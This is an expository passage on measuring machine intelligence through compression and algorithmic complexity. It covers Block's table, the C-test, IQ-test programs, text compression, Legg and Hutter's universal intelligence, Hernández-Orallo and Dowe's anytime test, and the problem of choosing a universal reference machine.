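McDermott reads Dowe and Hájek as accepting Block's argument and ruling out the table by its size, whereas he rejects the argument itself. He imagines a computer model of a person, Aunt Bertha, that thinks as she does. The model reads a line from the judge, updates its beliefs, replies and waits for the next line. Programmers often speed up such a loop by "unrolling" it, which means writing out several rounds one after another. Because the test lasts only an hour, an automatic procedure could in principle unroll the whole conversation and work out the reply to every possible input in advance, which would produce Block's table.

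Each step leaves the behaviour unchanged, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the intelligence would disappear. He argues that if the model had mental states, the table has them too.

The argument's weak point is how the answers get into the table. McDermott excludes a table filled in by a huge team of actors, because it would only record what the actors thought. But to write down Aunt Bertha's reply to a question, the unrolling procedure has to compute how the model would react, which amounts to running the model. By the standard McDermott applies to actors, the finished table looks like a recording of the model. The model and the table still differ, even though there is no sharp boundary between them.

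His table is enormous, but a short program can print it, using the model of Aunt Bertha and a procedure that lists the model's replies. The table's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, is therefore small. The table would satisfy Dowe and Hájek's compression requirement if the requirement concerned Kolmogorov complexity. To exclude the table, the requirement has to apply to the representation the machine uses, which a judge cannot check from the answers alone.

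Brevity helps much less against Searle. His rule book was a program from the start, and his argument does not depend on its length. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, describe Dowe and Hájek's reply as requiring the candidate to learn, but that does not help either. A patient person could carry out Wallace and Boulton's classification program by hand and sort the 217 seal skulls into classes without knowing that the numbers described skulls. A defender can answer that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person and rules, but the same answer applies to long rule books. The appeal to compression works against the Chinese Room only for someone who already believes, as Searle did not, that understanding a subject consists in having a compact, usable model of it.

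### Letter series of known difficulty

At about the same time, Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado independently developed the C-test, which used induction problems on their own rather than as part of a conversation. The C stands for comprehension, which they defined as finding the pattern that explains every symbol in a series without exceptions.

IQ tests have long used series to continue, and critics have long objected that more than one continuation can be defended. The C-test uses only series whose simplest pattern has no rival of similar complexity. To measure complexity it uses a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that Leonid Levin had introduced:

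Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs p that print x, of length(p) + log time(p).

With logarithms to base 2, a program of 20 bits that runs for 1,024 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30. Doubling the running time adds one bit. The time term also makes the quantity computable. Once a search finds a program that scores 30, it can abandon any other program whose length plus the logarithm of its running time so far reaches 30, so a program that never halts cannot stall the search.

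Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reprint three of the items:

| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … | d |

The first moves forward three letters at a time. The second interleaves a series that runs backwards from the letter a with one that moves forward two letters at a time. The third can be read as the groups c a b, d b c c and e c d d d. Each group starts one letter later than the one before and has one more copy of its final letter.

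The complexity figure is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) reports that the test ran from 7 to 14 because easier items looked trivial and its designers struggled with harder ones. Psychologists normally grade an item by the share of people who get it wrong. That doesn't work for machines, which have no natural population to sample, so deriving difficulty from the item itself is an advance.

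The test still depends on the choice of universal machine. The series a, d, g, j is simple only for a machine that has the order of the alphabet built in, and for series this short, a change of machine could alter the complexity by more than the whole range of the test. Choosing series for which no other pattern is nearly as simple reduces the problem but, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge, doesn't remove it.

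Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado gave the C-test to people who also took IQ tests, and the two sets of scores correlated strongly. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the trial as amateur and note that many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. The result is some evidence that calculated complexity tracks what people find hard, but it is not evidence that the C-test measures intelligence in anything other than people.

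### A small program takes the tests

Sanghi and Dowe tested that directly. Pritika Sanghi wrote a Perl program of about 960 lines as an undergraduate project at Monash. It used keywords to identify the type of question, then tried a fixed set of rules. For number series, these included adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, squares and the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. For word-completion questions, it searched a list of 25,143 words.

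| Test | Program's score | Stated human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck, eight tests | 95 to 112.5 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| Norwegian test | 60 | 100 |

The program scored above 100 on eight of the twelve tests and averaged 96. Sanghi and Dowe helped it by retyping most questions in a form it could read, and by giving it 1/n of a mark, the expected score from guessing, when it could not handle a question with n possible answers. The program did badly on tests that relied on general knowledge and language.

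Sanghi and Dowe based their conclusion on how little intelligence it takes to give an IQ test. The examiner reads out a list of questions and ignores the earlier answers, whereas Turing's judge can follow up on anything the candidate says. They suggested that judging a Turing test could itself be a test of intelligence, that judging the judges could be another, and so on.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that the Perl program also did well on the C-test, solving some of its most complex items and scoring slightly better overall than people did. Their paper replied to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who in 2011 had challenged AI researchers to submit their machines to IQ tests. They argued that IQ tests take for granted abilities that nearly all people share and a machine may lack. A test made up only of questions that current programs fail would merely separate people from machines,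 and would need replacing every few years.

The result also makes it harder to treat brevity as a sign of intelligence, because 960 lines is a very concise representation of how to pass an IQ test. Sanghi had studied the tests and supplied the kinds of rule that generate such series, so the program only had to pick one. In minimum message length terms, she had given it a short list of hypotheses well matched to the data, and finding that list was the harder part of the induction.

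### Predicting the next character

Ordinary text is much harder to cover with a list of rules. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney proposed measuring a machine's intelligence by how well it compresses English. Prediction connects this measure to Turing's test. A machine seems to need the same knowledge of the world to answer "What are roses?" as to guess how "Roses are" continues, and a good guess shortens the code for the next word.

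Mahoney argued that optimal compression is harder than passing the Turing test. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no. A machine that always says yes will seem human to a judge who asks once. But a compressor that gives yes a probability of 99% uses an average of 2.0 bits to encode each person's answer, whereas one with the right probabilities uses 0.88.

Mahoney's threshold was 1.3 bits per character, the figure used above for the size of the table. It came from experiments by Claude Shannon, and by Thomas Cover and Roger King, in which people predicted text of 26 letters and the space. Mahoney ran seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, and the best reached 1.86 and 1.94 bits per character respectively. He then swapped letters within words, whole words, or phrases to destroy different kinds of structure,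 and found that the better compressors lost more compression. They had been using some of the text's grammar and meaning as well as its spelling.

A compressor of this kind can average over many models, as Solomonoff's method does, and produce a one-part code without stating a theory of English. In *Compression and intelligence*, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Das (2011) argued that two-part compression suits agents with limited resources better, and is much more appropriate where agents have to cooperate and communicate. A weighted mixture of thousands of programs is very hard to communicate, but an agent that has settled on one hypothesis can tell a partner what it is, and the partner can then work out what the agent will expect next.

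Agents that predict by averaging over hypotheses don't strictly need two-part messages, because they could send each other their raw data and, if they had the same prior, would make the same forecasts. But a good explanation is by definition shorter than the data it explains, so there is still reason to send two-part messages where communication is limited.

### Does the model's own size count?

Mahoney's programs started each book with no data from any other, but the people who set his threshold had been reading English all their lives. A large language model is more like those people, because it has learned to predict text from a huge collection before the test. In short conversations, judges now often mistake such models for humans. Whether the models also compress text well depends on what the message has to include.

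A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.1 trillion bits. That is far too little for Block's table, but ample room for memorised answers to common questions. If the receiver doesn't have the model, the sender has to transmit it along with the text. The best program on Hardy's novel uses 1.94 bits per character, so the model could save no more than that, even if it predicted every character perfectly. It would have to encode at least 580 billion characters, or about 750,000 novels of that length, before the savings matched its own size. Sending the model to compress one book would make the message far longer, but the largest training collections exceed 580 billion characters, so a model can be a real compression of the text it learned from.

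The weights may also need fewer bits. By Wallace and Boulton's reasoning about means, the sender should state each weight only as precisely as the data justify. The sender can also avoid stating the weights. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained model, and after each passage is encoded and decoded, both train on it in the same way. The message then contains the training program and the encoded text, but no trained model. This is a one-part code, and it rewards a system for learning quickly rather than for what it already contains.

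A test can also ignore the model's size and measure the explanations it produces. In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues asked language models for formulas or Python programs that would reproduce number sequences of increasing complexity, and measured the length and compressibility of the results. The formulas got longer as the sequences became more complex, and some programs simply printed the sequence. *SuperARC* concludes that the models struggled to find compact explanations.

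The growth alone is weak evidence for that, because even a perfect reasoner needs longer programs for more complex sequences. Printing the target is a failure only if a shorter program exists. In a separate task, three forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences with a recursive pattern. One was right 70% of the time, and the other two barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. The chat models Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues name, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

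## From 2007: An intelligence test for any agent, stoppable at any time

The C-test and text compression both test prediction. Neither requires a candidate to choose between actions or learn what an action does by trying it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) extended Solomonoff's approach from prediction to action by defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

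In this test, an environment is a program that interacts with an agent in rounds. In each round it sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of a chimpanzee with three buttons and three cells, one of which holds a ball. The chimpanzee gets a banana for pressing the button that matches the ball's cell. It can learn the task from the bananas without an explanation, so the same set-up works for animals and machines that understand no language.

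### Every environment at once

Legg and Hutter's formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the sum.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more. This rewards the use of Occam's razor, because an agent that expects simple rules does better on average. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

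By this measure IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, scores highest. It uses Solomonoff's mixture of programs to choose its actions, but nobody can build it because it is uncomputable.

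### What stops the formula from being a test

K is uncomputable too, and the formula contains two infinite sums, one over environments and one over the rounds in each. It also ignores time, so a correct action counts the same whether it takes a second or a century. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe noted these problems in 2010 but thought fixing them would not be enough.

The weighting is another problem. They estimated that environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less, about sixteen of them, carry about 95% of the weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's slides on the paper give 99.6% for environments of up to 8 bits. Such figures assume that the total weight halves with each extra bit of length, so that the first four lengths together carry 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16 of it.

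Some codes spread the weight more evenly. If each program starts with a header that gives the length k of the rest in 2⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 bits, programs with up to 4 bits after the header have 78% of the weight. Those with more than 20 bits after it have about 5%, compared with a millionth under the halving rule. The complaint still holds in a weaker form, because most of the score depends on a few trivial environments.

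### Repairing the environments

To make complexity computable, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapted the Kt measure from the C-test:

Ktmax(μ) = the minimum, over programs p for μ, of length(p) + log(slowest response in the first n rounds).

Kt uses the total running time, but an environment can run forever, so they used its slowest response instead. This also makes slow environments rare, so an agent seldom has to wait long for its reward. The limit of n rounds is necessary because some environments keep getting slower, such as one that has to check whether each round's number is prime.

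Many short programs are useless as test environments, such as one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. The 2010 test uses only reward-sensitive environments, in which the agent always has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. An agent can still make a mistake it can't undo, as long as its later choices still affect its reward. Draughts doesn't meet this condition, because in some positions every move leads to a loss, but it would if a late defeat scored better than an early one.

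Rewards run from −1 to 1, and environments must be balanced, meaning that acting at random earns zero on average. If rewards were never negative, an agent that acted fast and at random would collect more and more. In one example, there are three cells, one holding a white ball and another a black ball. Pressing the button for a cell earns 1 if it holds the white ball, −1 if it holds the black ball and 0 if it is empty. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them and the black ball in none, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2. The other two buttons average −1/4 each, so pressing at random averages 0. A robot that always presses the button for the white ball's cell averages 1.

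The score uses the average reward, which rules out Legg and Hutter's cap on the total. If the total can't exceed 1, the average over n rounds can't exceed 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. But an agent could game the average by acting at random until it happened to be positive, and then stopping. To prevent this, if an agent makes its last move a fifth of the way through the time allowed, only the first fifth of its rewards count. Because the most recent rewards are discarded, an agent that stops after a lucky run loses the rewards from that run first.

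### The anytime algorithm

A fixed set of environments would be too hard for some agents and too easy for others, so the test adapts:

1. Set the complexity level ξ to 1 and the time slot τ to 1 microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment with complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent act in it for time τ, and record its average reward R.
4. Multiply ξ by 1 + R/2, and multiply τ by 1.5.
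5. Go back to step 2, unless time is up or someone stops the test. The score is the mean of all the values of R.

A reward of 1 raises the level by half, and a reward of −1 halves it. No environment comes up twice, so memorising one doesn't help the agent.

The slot starts so small because the examiner is supposed to know nothing about the agent's speed. The slot grows longer than 1 second after 35 rounds, which together take 2.9 seconds. An agent that needs about a second to act might score 0 in those rounds and 0.8 in each of the next ten. Its score would then be 8/45, or about 0.18, after a test of 2 minutes and 48 seconds. The first 35 rounds would make up 78% of the rounds in the average despite taking less than 2% of the time.

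Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted speed to count, but less in longer tests. With these settings, the penalty fades far too slowly for people. The agent in the example would need 70 rounds, which take 49 days, to raise its score to 0.4, half its usual reward. An examiner could start a person with a one-second slot, but the person's score would then not be comparable with that of a program that started at a microsecond.

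Tying the change in level to the size of the reward discourages a different trick. If the level moved by a fixed step, an agent could earn nearly 1 in an easy environment, narrowly fail the next one to return to the earlier level, and average about 0.5 without facing anything hard. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 multiplies the level by 1.5, and returning to the earlier level in one round takes a reward of −2/3, so the two rewards average 1/6.

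The score's meaning is less clear in a very long test. A successful agent moves up to harder environments until its rewards fall to around zero, and further rounds then lower its mean reward. Two agents that level off at very different complexities could therefore get similar scores. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected the mean to settle above zero, because complex environments usually contain simple patterns that a good agent can exploit, but they did not prove this.

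A second version of the algorithm ignores speed. It replaces the time slot with a number of steps, which starts at 1 and grows by half each round, rounded up: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and so on. Two agents that make the same choices get the same score, however long each takes. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on this one is probably slow but intelligent.

### People against Q-learning

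Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and three colleagues tried out a simplified test in anYnt, a Spanish project that, according to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, ran from September 2009 to December 2011. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, describes the prototype. Each environment is a set of cells with arbitrary links between them, because an ordinary grid would have favoured people, many animals and any program with built-in geometry. Two objects called Good and Evil move around in repeating patterns. The agent gains by landing on Good's cell and loses by landing on Evil's. It can see everything, but has to work out which object is which.

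In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tested 20 students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each person faced seven environments of 3 to 9 cells and made 350 moves in all. The researchers gave the same tests to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every reward.

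| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The difference between the means could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51), and the published statistics make it unlikely that people have a true lead of more than about 0.05. Both did worse in more complex environments, which is some evidence that calculated complexity tracks difficulty, even though the measure was only the compressed length of the objects' movement patterns.

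Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the tie as evidence against the test, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. This assumes part of what the test was supposed to measure, but few people would doubt that university staff have more general ability than Q-learning. The comparison did favour the algorithm, because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of its two settings on random environments and kept a good one, while the people had no practice.

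They judged the environments too simple. Nine cells allow at most 648 placements of Good, Evil and the agent, few enough for Q-learning to store in a table. The objects never reacted to the agent's actions. Each exercise was also independent of the others, so people could not build on what they had learned. The prototype had a fixed length and ignored speed, as Insa-Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge, so the trial provides little evidence about the anytime algorithm.

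### Adding other agents

The deeper problem is that random short programs almost never contain other intelligent agents, and a larger sample of environments would not have solved it. Comparative psychologists have found that young children and chimpanzees deal about equally well with the physical world, but children deal much better with the social one. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, likened testing with the universal distribution to evaluating agents for Mars.

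They proposed the Darwin–Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection (the second is Alfred Russel Wallace, not Chris). It begins with a simple environment and a population of random agents. At each step, an agent with average reward R dies with probability

δ(1 − R)/2 + ε,

and a new agent takes its place. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent averaging 0.5 has a 3.5% chance of dying at each step, and one averaging −0.5 has an 8.5% chance. From time to time a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay, which favours general adaptability over specialisation. The longer the process runs, the more capable the company in which a candidate has to succeed.

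The distribution is uncomputable, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggested approximating it by building each level of the test from agents that had passed the level below. They admitted that this moves a long way from intelligence as compression, but they kept a link to it, since an agent has to model the others to anticipate them, and a model is a compressed description of behaviour.

Nader Chmait, Dowe and others later used environments of this kind to measure groups of cooperating agents. They found that groups whose members could observe little did significantly better when the members communicated more.

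### The choice of universal machine

The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula depend on the machine that defines K, and the choice of machine can greatly change an agent's score. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable choice of universal prior can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or the score of any computable way of acting arbitrarily close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter had thought the choice mattered little, because switching between reasonable machines changes K by only a small constant.

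For example, suppose an agent always presses the left button, and we design a machine on which the one-bit program 0 is an environment that gives a reward of 2^(−k) in round k, as long as the agent has pressed only left. The machine also runs every program of an ordinary universal machine, but only with ten 1s in front, so it is universal and K rises by at most ten bits. The agent that always presses left now scores at least 1/2. An agent that presses right in the first round of that environment gets nothing there and at most 1/1,024 from all the others together, however clever it is.

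Prediction doesn't have this weakness. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, a bad machine adds only a limited number of errors, because each new symbol corrects the forecast. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that AIXI cannot have this guarantee, because one wrong action may make a reward permanently unreachable.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's rules would exclude the left-button environment, because nothing the agent does after a mistake makes any difference. But other biased environments satisfy the rules. One could give a reward of 1 for each press that matches the next item in a long irregular sequence and −1 for each that does not. With two buttons, this environment is balanced and reward-sensitive, and its program is short on a machine with the sequence built in. An agent that also has the sequence built in scores 1, while a learner can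 only guess. The main reply in the 2010 paper is that the machine matters less as the test includes more environments and more rounds. That helps against accidental bias but not deliberate bias, because a machine can contain any number of variations on the same sequence.

Another reply is to look for a natural machine, for example one that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* objects that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The left-button machine would also pass, since imitation takes only ten bits in one direction and a short program in the other. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) narrows the search a little by concluding that any class of machines with special advantages for induction must limit the weights its members give to other universal machines.

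*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes agreeing on one reference machine. That would make scores comparable, which is most of what a practical test needs, but it would not show that the agreed weights are right. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments, but raises the more basic objection that Occam's razor does not justify the weights.

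### Algorithmic complexity and human working time

Legg and Hutter's formula remains a common starting point, though researchers who need to calculate a score tend to replace most of it. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), on the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, adopts the formula but uses a finite list of tasks, each with a chosen weight. This avoids the uncomputable K but gives up the rule that was supposed to make the weights objective.

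Other recent work still links the measurement of intelligence to description length. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a new C-test that uses language models as its reference. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) compares the number of independent answers a system can give with the length of its description. Ned Block's giant table of conversations would score badly on that measure because it needs a separate entry for every answer. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that universal intelligence does not account for how much computation an agent uses. The paper measures both the work needed to reach a goal and the length of the program.

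Hernández-Orallo's recent work has moved from a single score to separate scales for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge. It uses written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands. Difficulty still comes from the question itself, as in the C-test, but the rubrics replace the calculation of complexity.

Many evaluators now use human working time instead. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours.

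The hours people need for a task reflect how hard it is to solve, which the complexity of its environment does not measure. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe noted that Go has simpler rules than chess, yet gets more elaborate the more one plays. A very hard task can therefore have a short description. But working time depends on who does the task and what they already know, and it is undefined for a task that no person can finish. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would still work beyond human intelligence.
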